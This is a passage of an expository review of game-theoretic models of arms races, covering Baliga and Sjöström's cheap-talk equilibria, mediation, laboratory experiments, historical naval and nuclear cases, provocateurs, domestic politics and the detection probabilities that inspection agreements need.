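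After two Dove messages, the multiplier condition depends only on the distribution of costs among Doves. The graph of the cumulative distribution is flat between cL and cH, for long enough that it falls below the line with slope 1/d. At a cost of 3/8, one-sixth of Doves have lower costs. Multiplying this share by d gives 0.25, which is less than 0.375, so the condition fails. A normal leader with a cost of 0.40 knows that some Doves are lying, but it still loses less on average by trusting another Dove (0.25) than by building (about 0.36).

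This makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because "everyone builds" is still an equilibrium after both leaders send the message "Dove". Talk has removed the reason the leaders could not expect restraint from each other, but each will hold back only if he does expect it.

### How much peace talk can produce

The main result of the 2004 paper is Theorem 2. It requires the multiplier condition and a technical assumption about the smoothness of F. It then states that for any δ above zero, however small, there is a level of µ below which the game with talk has an equilibrium where players hold back with probability at least 1 − δ. (The equilibrium is a perfect Bayesian one, meaning that each player chooses its best action at every stage and updates its beliefs from the messages it hears.)

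With talk, the probability of a race can fall smoothly towards zero as µ does, whereas without talk a race is certain whenever µ is above zero. A smaller µ makes posing as a Dove less rewarding, so a smaller group of Hawks is enough to satisfy equation (5). As µ approaches zero, almost every leader is normal.

For the uniform example with d = 1.5, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give these results:

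| µ | cL | cH | Neither builds | Both build | One arms alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 45.3% | 39.1% | 15.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.102 | 0.182 | 67.5% | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.064 | 87.7% | 4.7% | 7.6% |

In the first row, the exact probabilities are 29/64, 25/64 and 10/64.

Talk greatly reduces the chance of a race that would otherwise be certain, but that chance falls to "almost zero" only when dominant strategy types are extremely rare. If one leader in a hundred is such a type, the leaders still fail to achieve mutual restraint about a third of the time. If one in a thousand is, they fail about one time in eight. The share of leaders who are not normal falls only with the square root of µ, the probability of a dominant strategy type, so reducing µ to a hundredth reduces that share to about a tenth. To reach 96 per cent mutual restraint, µ has to be about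 0.0001.

Many of the remaining races are between leaders who both want to avoid one. At µ = 0.05, a normal leader meets a fairly tough one in 20 cases out of 64, and these account for most of the 25 cases in which both build. Neither leader would arm if it were sure the other would not. After hearing each other's messages, they would have good reason to talk again, but the model allows only one round. A second round might also undo the sorting. If a Hawk and a Dove could usually reach an agreement afterwards, a leader would lose less by saying Hawk, and some very tough leaders might start saying it too.

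### The cost of trusting a Dove

A normal leader who says Dove in the example has a one-in-eight chance of meeting a very tough rival and losing 1.5. Baliga and Sjöström argue that no scheme based on talk can eliminate this danger. In any equilibrium of the game with talk in which a race is not certain, types whose dominant strategy is to arm must sometimes face opponents who don't arm. Preventing this would require those types to reveal themselves, and they won't, because a warned rival would arm.

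However, most of the leaders who exploit normal ones are not dominant strategy types. At µ = 0.001, about 4 per cent of leaders are very tough, but only 0.1 per cent would build against a rival they knew to be peaceful. The others build after two Doves because they fear the rival is very tough too, and weapons are cheap enough that they would rather not take the chance. The normal leader suffers the same loss either way. So when a country arms after friendly talks, its rival can't infer that it wanted an advantage all along.

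### Other ways the talks could go

Theorem 2 shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. Every game with cheap talk also has "babbling" equilibria, in which players ignore all messages. If each leader expects the other to ignore its messages, neither has any reason to choose its words carefully or to listen. Under the multiplier condition, both then build.

Equations (5) and (6) have a second solution, which gives another equilibrium with the same three groups in different proportions. As µ approaches zero, cL falls to zero but cH rises to the median cost, so half of all leaders say Hawk and half say Dove. Two leaders who send the same message keep the peace and two who send different messages race, so mutual restraint occurs only about half the time. At µ = 0.05, the second solution has cutoffs of about 0.072 and 0.453 and gives mutual restraint 44.5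 per cent of the time, almost the same as the first solution. One side arms alone in only 8 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent under the first solution, but both build more often. At µ = 0.01, mutual restraint occurs only 49 per cent of the time under the second solution, compared with 68 per cent under the first.

Li and Wang (2013), in *Computing Equilibria of Semi-algebraic Economies Using Triangular Decomposition and Real Solution Classification*, point out that Baliga and Sjöström did not say whether there were further equilibria. They rewrote the conditions for uniform costs as a system of polynomial equations, to which they could apply a general algebraic method of counting solutions. When d is 1.5, a little substitution is enough. Combining equations (5) and (6) gives

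µ = 2cH²(1 − 2cH) / [(3 − 4cH)²(1 − cH)].

As cH goes from 0 to 1/2, the right-hand side rises from zero to a peak of about 0.056, then falls back to zero. For any µ below the peak, there are two equilibria of this three-group form, and above it there are none. This doesn't rule out informative equilibria with some other structure.

The scheme fails even at µ = 0.056, when fewer than 6 per cent of leaders are dominant strategy types, because the groups no longer sort themselves. A larger gain from arming alone makes posing as a Dove more attractive, and saying Hawk stays attractive only if there are more Hawks to make peace with. But more Hawks also mean more races for a sincere Dove, and eventually no pair of cutoffs keeps both groups of Doves and the Hawks content. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström give a different reason for needing a small µ, which is that nothing can persuade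 a leader to trust a rival who is likely to be a dominant strategy type. That reason doesn't explain the failure at 0.056, where a rival is unlikely to be one.

The largest workable µ also depends on d, the loss from being left behind. With the same uniform costs, it falls from 0.056 when d is 1.5 to about 0.022 when d is 3 and about 0.006 when d is 10. So this form of talk becomes less dependable as the loss from falling behind grows.

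In a prisoner's dilemma, where every leader is a dominant strategy type, Aumann's objection applies fully. Talk can also fail when most leaders prefer mutual restraint, if their information has a different structure. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, two countries are both uncertain about the military balance and can exchange messages before acting. Acharya and Ramsay found that in many situations these messages did not enable the countries to cooperate.

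### Whether a mediator would help

A mediator with no power to enforce anything could listen to each side privately and decide what to pass on. By the revelation principle, a suitable mediator could produce any outcome that the leaders can reach by talking directly. It would do this by collecting their reports and recommending actions to them. The important question is whether a mediator could also achieve restraint where direct talk fails.

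In 2004, Baliga and Sjöström left open whether a mediator could improve on direct talk. Banks and Calvert had shown in 1992 that efficiency may require a mediator in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. In the arms race game, a mediator can add little when dominant strategy types are rare, because direct talk already comes close to the best outcome. In 2011, Baliga and Sjöström still listed whether a mediator could produce peace at values of µ for which cheap talk fails as a question for future research.

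Work on other games gives some grounds for optimism. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2011) compares mediation with direct talks in a conflict between parties with private information. It finds that a mediator reduces the probability of conflict more than direct talks do when the conflict is intense or the private information is significant. The mediator does this by being imprecise about what it has heard. A party that admits something directly to its opponent cannot control how the opponent uses the admission, whereas a mediator can base its recommendations on the admission without revealing all of it.

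Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study a class of games closer to the arms race game, in that the players' private types are independent and each player wants to do more of something when the others do. They show that whether mediated talk can work depends first on which types care most about the others' behaviour. If the types inclined towards higher actions benefit less from higher actions by others, a mediator can never get useful information out of the players, whatever the distribution of types. Firms that compete on price and have private costs are an example. A high-cost firm wants to charge more, but it gains less than a low-cost firm when its rivals raise their prices, because it earns less on each sale.

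If the two preferences point the same way, mediated talk can work when the relevant extreme type is far enough from the average. In Dai and Merotto's scheme, players tell the mediator whether their type is above or below a cutoff, and the mediator sometimes reveals that every report was low. In their main case, a player who reports a low type makes the others behave less favourably but learns more about what they will do. Fairly tough leaders make a similar trade when they say Hawk. Dai and Merotto also find that public cheap talk needs a wider separation of types than mediation does, and that it conveys nothing in some markets where a mediator could help.

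By Dai and Merotto's criterion, the arms race game is a promising case. If building counts as the higher action, the leaders most inclined to build also suffer least when the rival builds, since they lose only µ while a leader who holds back loses d. But the comparison is only suggestive, because players in Dai and Merotto's games choose from a continuous range of actions and respond to small changes in what they expect, whereas a leader in the arms race game either builds or does not. Neither their results nor those of Hörner and colleagues establish whether a mediator could prevent the race in the 2004 game once µ is too large for direct talk to do so.

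## What experiments and naval diplomacy show about talk

In the three-group equilibrium, moderately tough leaders make peace by sounding hawkish to each other. Real people may well not discover such a code. In *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, Khan (2017) tested a simplified version of the 2004 game with 160 students at the University of Birmingham. Talk worked much better than the theory predicts, though probably not for the reasons the theory gives.

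### The arms race game with real players

Each student played once, for money, against an anonymous partner. The gain from arming alone was 5 points and the loss from being left behind was 11, with each point worth 50 pence. For one student in ten, arming cost 3 points, which made it a dominant strategy. For four in ten, it cost 5.1. The other half had a high cost, which was 9 in two of the four treatments and 8 in the other two. At 9, high-cost players can hold back even if everyone with a lower cost arms. At 8, fear of being left behind is supposed to make them arm too. Khan called the choices X and Y to keep students from thinking about weapons. In half the treatments, partners could first chat by computer for three minutes and write almost anything they liked.

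| | No messages | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| **High cost of 9 (fear should stop)** | 22 of 40 armed | 3 of 40 armed |
| **High cost of 8 (fear should reach everyone)** | 26 of 40 armed | 3 of 40 armed |

In the second row, the number of pairs in which neither side armed rose from 3 of 20 to 17 of 20.

Without messages, fear spread beyond the aggressive types. Arming was a dominant strategy for only four students in each treatment, so at least 22 of the 26 who armed in the second row would have preferred mutual restraint. But the theory predicts that all 40 students in that row would arm, and the difference from the 22 who armed in the first row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Khan suggests that the students did not reason through enough steps, or that some in the first row settled on the equilibrium in which everyone arms.

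The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. Suppose a player with a cost of 8 expects everyone with a lower cost to arm and everyone else with a high cost to hold back. That player then earns 8.5 points on average from either arming or holding back. Accounting for the exact number of each type among the other 19 people in the room makes arming worth more, but only by about 8 pence. The experiment therefore barely tests the multiplier condition.

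Khan does not report what the students wrote, so we cannot tell whether any of them used a hawkish message to identify themselves. If everyone else followed the three-group scheme, a student with the middle cost would average 10.94 points by saying Hawk and 11.40 by posing as a Dove and then arming, so the three-group equilibrium does not exist with these payoffs. Arming is almost a dominant strategy for such a student, who loses only a tenth of a point by arming against a peaceful partner. If the students had followed the scheme anyway, only 41 per cent of pairs would have avoided arming altogether, compared with 85 per cent after chatting in the second row.

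Something outside the model must have helped. Only three students armed in each chat treatment, so at least one of the four with a dominant strategy to arm held back, although arming against a peaceful partner would have earned that student another pound. A dislike of breaking promises or a reluctance to exploit someone after a friendly chat would explain this. *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas* cites several earlier experiments in which some subjects were averse to lying. The 2004 model does not include such an aversion. It could be counted as part of a leader's cost of arming, but that cost would then depend on what the leader had said, and the messages would no longer be cheap talk.

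### Promises in simpler stag hunts

Other experimenters have left out private costs and directly tested Aumann's objection that a promise of restraint carries no information. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, did this with 252 participants in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing partners. In each pair, one player marked its intended action on a slip of paper, and the other read the slip before choosing. In terms of the arms race game, the cost of arming was 20, the gain from arming alone was 10, and the loss from being left behind was 40, 80 or 90.

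Senders promised restraint 95 per cent of the time, and both players held back in 86 per cent of pairings. Without messages, both held back in 13 to 21 per cent of pairings, depending on the payoffs. Raising the loss from 40 to 90 made no appreciable difference when players could send messages, even though a player facing the largest loss should trust its partner only if it is at least seven-eighths sure that its partner will hold back.

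The participants were willing to lie when they stood to gain. In a prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran as a comparison, senders promised cooperation 79 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of all moves were cooperative. This fits Baliga and Sjöström's view that talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma. It also suggests that honesty alone cannot explain the good results in the stag hunt.

Part of the explanation may be that a promise can change what the sender wants to do. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the other player believed it. In a stag hunt, a promise of restraint is self-committing if the sender has not yet decided whether to arm. A sender who has already decided to arm is in the position Aumann described. Charness tested whether this timing matters by having some senders record their choice before writing the message.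 Behaviour then came closer to Aumann's prediction, and the results were not dramatically different from those without communication. Talks between governments may likewise achieve less once both have ordered their weapons.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that talk had much weaker effects. Their 160 subjects in Manchester played ten rounds, with a new opponent each round. In the treatments with talk, both players announced their intentions at the same time. In one game, a player who armed earned the same whatever the opponent did, so had no reason to mislead. In the other, a player who armed earned more if the opponent held back, as in the arms race game.

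| | Neither arms, no talk | Neither arms, with talk | Promises kept after both promised restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No reason to mislead** | 2% | 70% | over 96% |
| **Reason to mislead** | 5.5% | 18.5% | under 50% |

In the second game, talk also raised the share of pairs in which only one player armed, from 27 to 47 per cent. The share in which neither armed rose by less.

It is hard to say why promises worked so well in Barcelona and so badly in Manchester. Risk doesn't explain the difference, because the second Manchester game requires the same seven-eighths confidence as the harshest Barcelona one. In Charness's experiment, only one player sent messages, which were handwritten, whereas in Manchester both players typed theirs. But messages from both players can work better than messages from one. Charness reports that when Cooper and colleagues tested a game like the first Manchester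 one in 1992, mutual restraint reached 90 per cent with two-way messages and only 53 per cent with one-way messages.

Private information seems to make promises less reliable. Khan describes an experiment by McDaniel (2011) in which only one of the two players knew whether they were playing a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Talk benefited the informed player only when the stag hunt carried little risk.

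Players can also judge a partner by its past actions. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares messages with information about what a partner did in the previous round, in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game of chicken. Messages were more effective than this information when the game's structure gave players good reason to believe them, and less effective when it did not.

### Arming when nobody stands to gain

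The experiments on messages mostly use abstract choices. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) built a game that looks more like an arms race, but the players could not communicate. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds in which the students earned money. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player could spend one Australian dollar on a "rocket", which the instructions called a token. A player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost everything they had earned from the task so far and 90 per cent of what they would earn later. If the players had equal numbers, a strike ruined both.

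A strike never earned the attacker anything. If both players cared only about money and knew this about each other, neither would ever buy a rocket. But players in the basic version spent an average of AU$7.22 on rockets out of a possible AU$12, and in 13 of 29 pairs, one player struck the other. Most of these attackers struck as soon as they were one rocket ahead.

The results varied greatly by setting. When one side started half a rocket ahead, so that the two could never be equal, 21 of 30 pairs ended in a strike. Letting unequal pairs bargain over extra money in every round cut this to 7 of 26. When players couldn't see each other's rockets, only 3 of 29 pairs ended in a strike, although they bought about as many rockets as in the basic version.

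The game as designed has no aggressive types, but subjects bring their own motives, which their partners cannot see. Three players in the basic version struck in the final round, when a strike cost money and could no longer protect them. Even a few such players would give others reason to worry, much as rare dominant-strategy types do in the 2004 model. The experiment cannot separate that worry from confusion or spite as a cause of strikes, though Abbink and colleagues spent about 25 minutes of each session making sure everyone understood the rules.

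All these players risked small sums. A student in Birmingham could lose at most £5.50 by trusting the wrong partner. In a survey of conflict experiments, Abbink warns that results from an artificial setting may apply less well outside the laboratory. A student who gives up a pound to keep a promise might not keep one as a minister responsible for a country's survival. In the three-group equilibrium, talk becomes less dependable as the loss from being left behind grows. Charness did not find this effect, but all the losses in that experiment were worth less than a dollar.

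### Four cases from diplomatic history

Governments have taken much larger risks on the strength of each other's words. In the 2004 paper, Baliga and Sjöström use four historical cases to illustrate how different types of leader might negotiate. In their terms, a sincere Dove is a normal leader, an insincere Dove is a very tough one, and a Hawk is a fairly tough one. Applied to the four cases, the labels give these predictions:

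| Case | Messages | Types | Outcome in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naval talks, 1912** | Britain Dove, Germany Hawk | Britain normal, Germany fairly tough | Both build |
| **Naval accord, 1935** | Both Dove | Britain normal, Germany very tough | Germany builds alone |
| **Test ban, 1963** | Both Dove | Both normal | Neither builds |
| **Reagan and the Soviet Union** | United States Hawk, Soviet message unlabelled | United States fairly tough | Depends on the Soviet message |

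The cases from 1935 and 1963 could not have counted against the model, because it allows every outcome after two Dove messages. An observer can tell sincere Doves from insincere ones only by what they do next, so calling Hitler an insincere Dove describes his later conduct without explaining it. A fair test would need someone to classify the messages in many negotiations without knowing how they ended. It would also need to focus on cases with at least one Hawk, where the model gives a definite prediction.

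The 1935 accord limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one. Citing Henry Kissinger's history of diplomacy, Baliga and Sjöström write that the British knew Hitler's strength was hard to assess but thought trusting him was worth the risk. They also quote Goebbels, who boasted in 1940 that Germany had kept its enemies in the dark until it was well armed. The boast is good evidence of bad faith, but Goebbels made it five years after the British had to decide.

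The accord also fits the model's two choices poorly. The Treaty of Versailles had left Germany with a very small navy and no submarines, so the 35 per cent limit allowed a large build-up. Britain was soon rearming too, so it was not a sincere Dove that held back while its rival built.

The 1963 treaty has a similar problem. Baliga and Sjöström cautiously suggest that both superpowers may have been sincere Doves. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but both sides kept testing underground and building new weapons, so they showed restraint only if the choice in question was whether to test above ground. Each side could also detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, so neither had to rely on the other's word.

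In 1912 Churchill, then head of the British navy, proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, in which neither Britain nor Germany would start new battleships. Baliga and Sjöström write that Germany's hawkish response triggered an arms race, and they rely on Churchill's own later account for Britain's sincerity. The model makes a definite prediction for this case, which is that a Dove and a Hawk will both build. But the two countries had already been racing to build Dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship, for several years, so almost any theory would have predicted that they would continue. Britain was also ahead, and a year's pause would have preserved its lead, so a tough British government could have made the same offer as a normal one.

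Two implications of the label for Germany are easier to dispute. One is that Germany would have held back if Britain had sounded hawkish too. The other is that Germany was not a dominant strategy type, since such a government would have accepted the holiday and built anyway. The second is wrong if Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German naval office, meant to build his fleet whatever Britain did. Even a government determined to build had no strong reason to pose as a Dove, because battleships take years to build in yards that are hard to hide, and a false promise would have gained it little. German leaders also wanted a British promise of neutrality in a European war, so the 1912 talks were a bargain over alliances as well as an exchange of signals about ships.

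Reagan's case is the hardest to fit to the model. He called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and Baliga and Sjöström treat this as a hawkish strategy that did not stop him from concluding successful arms control talks later, once he was convinced that the Soviets would not take advantage of the United States. They don't say whether the Soviet message was Hawk or Dove, although the model's prediction depends on it. If it was also Hawk, both sides should have stopped building immediately, but they were still deploying new missiles in 1983. Dove better describes Mikhail Gorbachev's offers of deep cuts after he took power in 1985, but then the model predicts a race. Instead, the two countries signed a treaty in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles.

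A model with several rounds of talk and a change of Soviet leader might explain this, but the 2004 game has neither. The 1987 treaty also let each side send inspectors to the other's missile sites, so Reagan did not have to rely on Gorbachev's word.

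## How provocateurs, domestic politics and forced disclosure can undo restraint

The two leaders in the arms race game hear only from each other and answer to no one at home. Nobody can force them to disclose their weapons, and they talk before they decide whether to arm. Changing any one of these conditions can lead to an arms race or a war that restraint would have avoided.

### Provocation by a known extremist

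In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist to country A who always wants A to arm but prefers that B hold back. The extremist knows A's cost of arming and makes one public statement before the two countries choose. The statement can influence their choices even though it is cheap talk and both countries know what the extremist wants.

Take the earlier example in which costs are uniform between 0 and 2, d is 1.5 and µ is 0.05. Without an extremist, each country arms if its cost is below 0.18, and 83 per cent of the time neither does. With an extremist, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give this equilibrium:

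| A's cost | Extremist | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.44** | Stays silent | Arms | Arms if its cost is below 0.54 |
| **0.44 to 1.14** | Provokes | Arms | Arms if its cost is below 1.50 |
| **Above 1.14** | Stays silent | Holds back | Arms if its cost is below 0.54 |

After a provocation, B expects A to arm, so B arms too unless it is one of the quarter of types that never would. A then faces a 75 per cent chance of an armed rival, so it arms at any cost up to 1.14. The extremist provokes B only when doing so changes A's choice, because otherwise the provocation would only make B more likely to arm. A arms anyway if its cost is below 0.44 and holds back anyway if its cost is above 1.14. The leaders who respond to provocation are therefore moderates who would have held back without the extremist.

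Silence alarms B as well, because it rules out these moderates. If the extremist stays silent, A arms with a probability of 34 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if there is no extremist. B therefore becomes more willing to arm, and so does A. Overall, the extremist's presence reduces the chance that neither side arms from 83 to 31 per cent. Talks between the leaders stopped fear from spreading because they set apart a middle group that would otherwise have armed, whereas the extremist sets apart leaders whose restraint would have reassured B.

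Neither side gains by being the only one to ignore a provocation. If A's cost is 0.60, it loses about 1.13 on average by holding back and 0.59 by arming. B expects A to arm, so B would lose 1.5 by holding back.

Both sides could gain by ignoring a provocation together. The provocation reveals that A is not a dominant strategy type, so restraint by A and by most types of B would also be an equilibrium. But if B proposed this, A might suspect B of looking for an unarmed victim, and Aumann's objection to promises of restraint applies too. B's leader may also lose popularity by looking weak. Baliga and Sjöström show that if answering a provocation is worth more than d − µ to B's leader, then under two further conditions on the distribution of costs, no peaceful response remains possible. Without this political reward, there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the extremist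 from the start, so the basic model explains how a provocation can work but does not predict that it will.

Baliga and Sjöström apply the model to the attack on India's parliament in December 2001, which they attribute to militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI. India mobilised, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. On their account, the attack was a mildly encouraging sign about Pakistan's leaders, because the ISI would have had no need to provoke India if it had thought they were committed hawks. This reading is hard to test without independent evidence of what the leaders wanted, because an attack is consistent with moderate leaders, while the absence of one is consistent with either very hawkish or very peaceful leaders.

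The result depends on d being larger than µ. In a game like chicken, a more aggressive B would make A back down, and a hawkish extremist would have no reason to provoke anyone. A pacifist could instead get A to back down by holding a peace rally, but only by making B bolder.

In this example, adding a second provocateur, in country B, further reduces the chance that neither side arms, to 23 per cent. But a second provocateur need not make matters worse, because that extremist's statements reveal something about B, which can make A's more peaceful leaders harder to provoke.

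### Leaders who can lose office

Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström (2011), in *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, ask how a leader's need for support at home affects the spiral of fear. In their model, citizens have different costs of arming, just as leaders do. After both countries have acted, each citizen supports the leader only if the leader's choice was the best response to the rival given that citizen's own cost of arming.

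Suppose 20 per cent of citizens are hawks, who always want to arm, and 10 per cent are doves, who never do. The other 70 per cent want to match the rival. A leader who arms against a peaceful rival keeps the support of only the hawks, and one who holds back against an armed rival keeps only the doves. If a leader needs less than 10 per cent support to stay in office, he or she can survive either mistake, and the country is a dictatorship. A leader who needs 15 per cent can survive arming unnecessarily but not holding back against an armed rival. Baliga and colleagues call this a limited democracy. In a full democracy, the leader needs the median citizen's support and can survive only by matching the rival.

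Staying in office therefore gives leaders an extra reason to arm or hold back. If d and µ are still 1.5 and 0.05 and office is worth 0.3, leaders arm when their own cost is below these levels:

| Chance that the rival arms | Dictatorship | Limited democracy | Full democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.20 | 0.23 | Never arms |
| **50%** | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| **80%** | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.39 |

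The leader of a limited democracy is the most hawkish in every case, because voters punish restraint but not aggression. The leader of a full democracy is the most peaceful when the rival is probably peaceful, but more hawkish than a dictator when the rival will probably arm. Two full democracies can therefore reassure each other. If one becomes a dictatorship, voters in the other begin to fear restraint instead of rewarding it. Baliga and colleagues give the example of Neville Chamberlain, who had to resign after appeasing Hitler.

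Limited democracies are the most hawkish only because the model assumes that hawks outnumber doves. If doves outnumbered hawks, a leader who needed a middling level of support could survive unwise restraint but not unnecessary arming, and limited democracies would be the most peaceful regimes.

The result on full democracies rests on three assumptions that cannot all be true. The proof requires the median citizen's cost to be closer to d than to µ. But Baliga and colleagues also assume that hawks outnumber doves and that the distribution of costs, F, is concave. Together, these two assumptions put more than half of citizens below the midpoint between µ and d, so the median must be closer to µ. Dropping concavity removes the contradiction, but some other condition, such as a limit on how tightly costs cluster, must then guarantee a single equilibrium. The result on limited democracies does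 not need the assumption about the median.

Baliga and colleagues tested the model on disputes between countries from 1816 to 2000, ranging from threats and shows of force to wars. They classified countries using a standard democracy score from −10 to 10, counting those between −3 and 3 as limited democracies. Their main analysis covers 40,786 observations, each of one pair of countries in one year, and 5 per cent of these included a new dispute. It allows for lasting differences between pairs, such as distance or an old enmity. Their estimates imply the following differences:

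| Pair of countries | Odds of a dispute, compared with two limited democracies |
|---|---|
| **Dictatorship and limited democracy** | 42% lower |
| **Full democracy and dictatorship** | 43% lower |
| **Two dictatorships** | 44% lower |
| **Full and limited democracy** | 50% lower |
| **Two full democracies** | 75% lower |

As the model predicts, pairs of limited democracies were the most likely to have a dispute and pairs of full democracies the least likely. The model also predicts that a full democracy will have more conflict with a limited democracy than with a dictatorship, but the estimates show slightly less, although the difference is small compared with the margin of error.

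The evidence on limited democracies comes mainly from before the Second World War, since there were few of them afterwards. Many of the earlier ones were European powers with far-flung interests, including Britain until 1879. Baliga and colleagues control for whether a pair includes a major power, and the pattern also holds when they control for recent moves towards democracy. However, the data record only when disputes began, not whether leaders acted aggressively because they feared losing office.

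### Why secrecy can protect a weak state

Arms inspections can take away a weak state's protection. Baliga and Sjöström explain why with a simple version of the model from their 2008 paper, *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*. A weak country, B, invests in a weapons programme that may fail. A major power, A, sees how much B invests and can work out the probability that B is armed, but only B knows whether the programme succeeded. B can prove the result to A or keep quiet, but cannot fake the evidence. A then decides whether to attack.

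B does not know why A might attack. A greedy A wants something B has, such as natural resources, and B's weapons would deter it. A fearful A would rather live in peace but worries, for example, that B's weapons will reach terrorists. For a fearful A, the weapons are the reason to attack. The model therefore has two thresholds. The greedy type attacks if the probability that B is armed is below the first threshold, and the fearful type attacks if it is above the second. Suppose the thresholds are 30 and 60 per cent:

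| What A believes about B | Greedy A | Fearful A |
|---|---|---|
| **Certainly unarmed** | Attacks | Holds back |
| **30 to 60 per cent likely to be armed** | Holds back | Holds back |
| **Certainly armed** | Holds back | Attacks |

If the investment is affordable and B does not value the weapons much for their own sake, B's best plan is to invest just enough for a 30 per cent chance of success and keep the result secret. Neither type of A then attacks. B hides a success because revealing it would lead the fearful type to attack, and hides a failure because revealing it would lead the greedy type to attack.

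If inspectors reveal the result whether B likes it or not, the greedy type of A will attack an unarmed B and the fearful type will attack an armed B. If B thinks A is 70 per cent likely to be greedy, the same investment now carries a 58 per cent chance of attack. B can reduce this to 34 per cent by investing enough to have a 90 per cent chance of being armed. Compulsory inspection then leads to a larger weapons programme and a risk of war that did not exist before. If B thinks A is probably fearful, however, inspection gives B a good reason to stay unarmed, although the greedy type would still attack.

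The argument requires B to be uncertain about A's motives. If B knew that A was fearful, an unarmed B would invite inspectors, so A would conclude from a refusal that B was armed. If B knew that A was greedy, an armed B would show its weapons, so A would take silence as a sign of weakness. Secrecy could not last in either case, unless B faced several rivals with different motives.

The order of the thresholds also matters. If the fearful type attacked at 30 per cent and the greedy type backed off only at 60, no level of doubt would deter both. B might still prefer secrecy, but would have to accept some risk of attack.

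Baliga and Sjöström's main example is Saddam Hussein, who had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and did not reveal the truth in either period. This ambiguity did not prevent the US-led invasion of 2003, whose stated purpose was to disarm Iraq. In the model, B knows both thresholds and can choose an investment between them, but a real government has to guess how much suspicion its rival will tolerate. A wrong guess may bring on the attack that secrecy was meant to prevent.

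### Arming before the peace talks

In the 2004 arms race game, leaders talk before deciding whether to build weapons. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) reverses the order. Two sides first decide in secret whether to arm, then negotiate over a prize, and fight if their demands are incompatible. Expecting peace talks can affect whether each side arms.

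Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize, an armed side beats an unarmed one seven times in eight, and arming costs 14 per cent of the prize. Without talks, an armed side demands 70 per cent, what it could expect from fighting an unarmed rival. An unarmed side gives way, so war breaks out only when both are armed. In equilibrium, each side arms with probability 60 per cent, so the chance of war is 36 per cent.

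If the two sides first meet and reveal their strength to each other, and this settles one in sixteen of the disputes between two armed sides, the chance of war falls to about 34 per cent, provided nobody changes how often they arm. But fear of fighting another armed side helped discourage each side from arming. With these numbers, arming is the better choice unless an armed side faces a 60 per cent chance of war. Since talks now prevent some of those wars, the probability that each side arms has to rise to 64 per cent to bring an armed side's chance of war back to 60 per cent. The overall chance of war becomes 64 per cent of 60 per cent, or about 38 per cent, which is higher than without talks.

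A mediator can avoid this problem without any power to enforce a settlement:

| Institution | Chance that a side arms | Chance of war | Average total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No talks** | 60% | 36% | 0.76 |
| **Direct talks** | 64% | 38% | 0.74 |
| **Mediation** | 53% | 25% | 0.80 |

The mediator hears from each side in private and then proposes a division. When only one side is armed, the mediator usually proposes a 70–30 split but occasionally an equal one. An armed side that receives an equal offer cannot tell whether its rival is armed too, and accepts because fighting would bring it no more on average. Unarmed sides therefore do slightly better than in direct talks, while armed sides get no more than they could expect from fighting. Both effects make arming less attractive. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that no other institution with the same information and no money of its own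 could do better, even one designed to discourage arming.

The mediator must sometimes be willing to let talks fail. If two sides that both claimed to be armed could always count on a settlement, unarmed sides would make the same claim. In this example, mediation still ends in war 88 per cent of the time when both sides are armed. A mediator who was pressured to rescue every negotiation would lose much of this advantage.

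Mediation's advantage over direct talk also depends on what the sides are hiding. In the model by Meirowitz and colleagues, each side's strength affects what its rival can expect from a war, so the mediator's ability to keep it confidential matters. They cite work by Fey and Ramsay on a case closer to the arms race game, in which each side knows only its own cost of war and mediation is no better than direct talk.

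The harm done by direct talks has been proved only for a middle range of arming costs, about 13.3 to 15 per cent of the prize in this example. The model also assumes that arming is secret. Hidden weapons cannot deter anyone, and a side certain of peace would secretly save the money by not arming. If the rivals could observe each other's weapons, arming might prevent a war. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether spying or inspections would increase or reduce arming.

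## Agreements that need inspection

Promises alone cannot produce restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, but an agreement can hold if each side is likely to discover cheating in time to respond.

### How likely detection must be

Let T be a country's payoff from advancing alone, C its payoff from mutual restraint, R its payoff from a mutual race, and S its payoff from holding back while its rival advances. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > C > R > S. Suppose two countries agree to hold back, and each threatens to resume the race if it catches the other cheating. A country that complies gets C. One that cheats gets R if its rival finds out in time and T otherwise. If q is the chance of timely detection, complying is at least as good as cheating when

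C ≥ qR + (1 − q)T, or q ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development with the illustrative payoffs T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6. A country gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so the chance of timely detection has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent, to deter cheating. The minimum is 40 per cent in the first payoff table above, where T is 2, C is 0 and R is −3.

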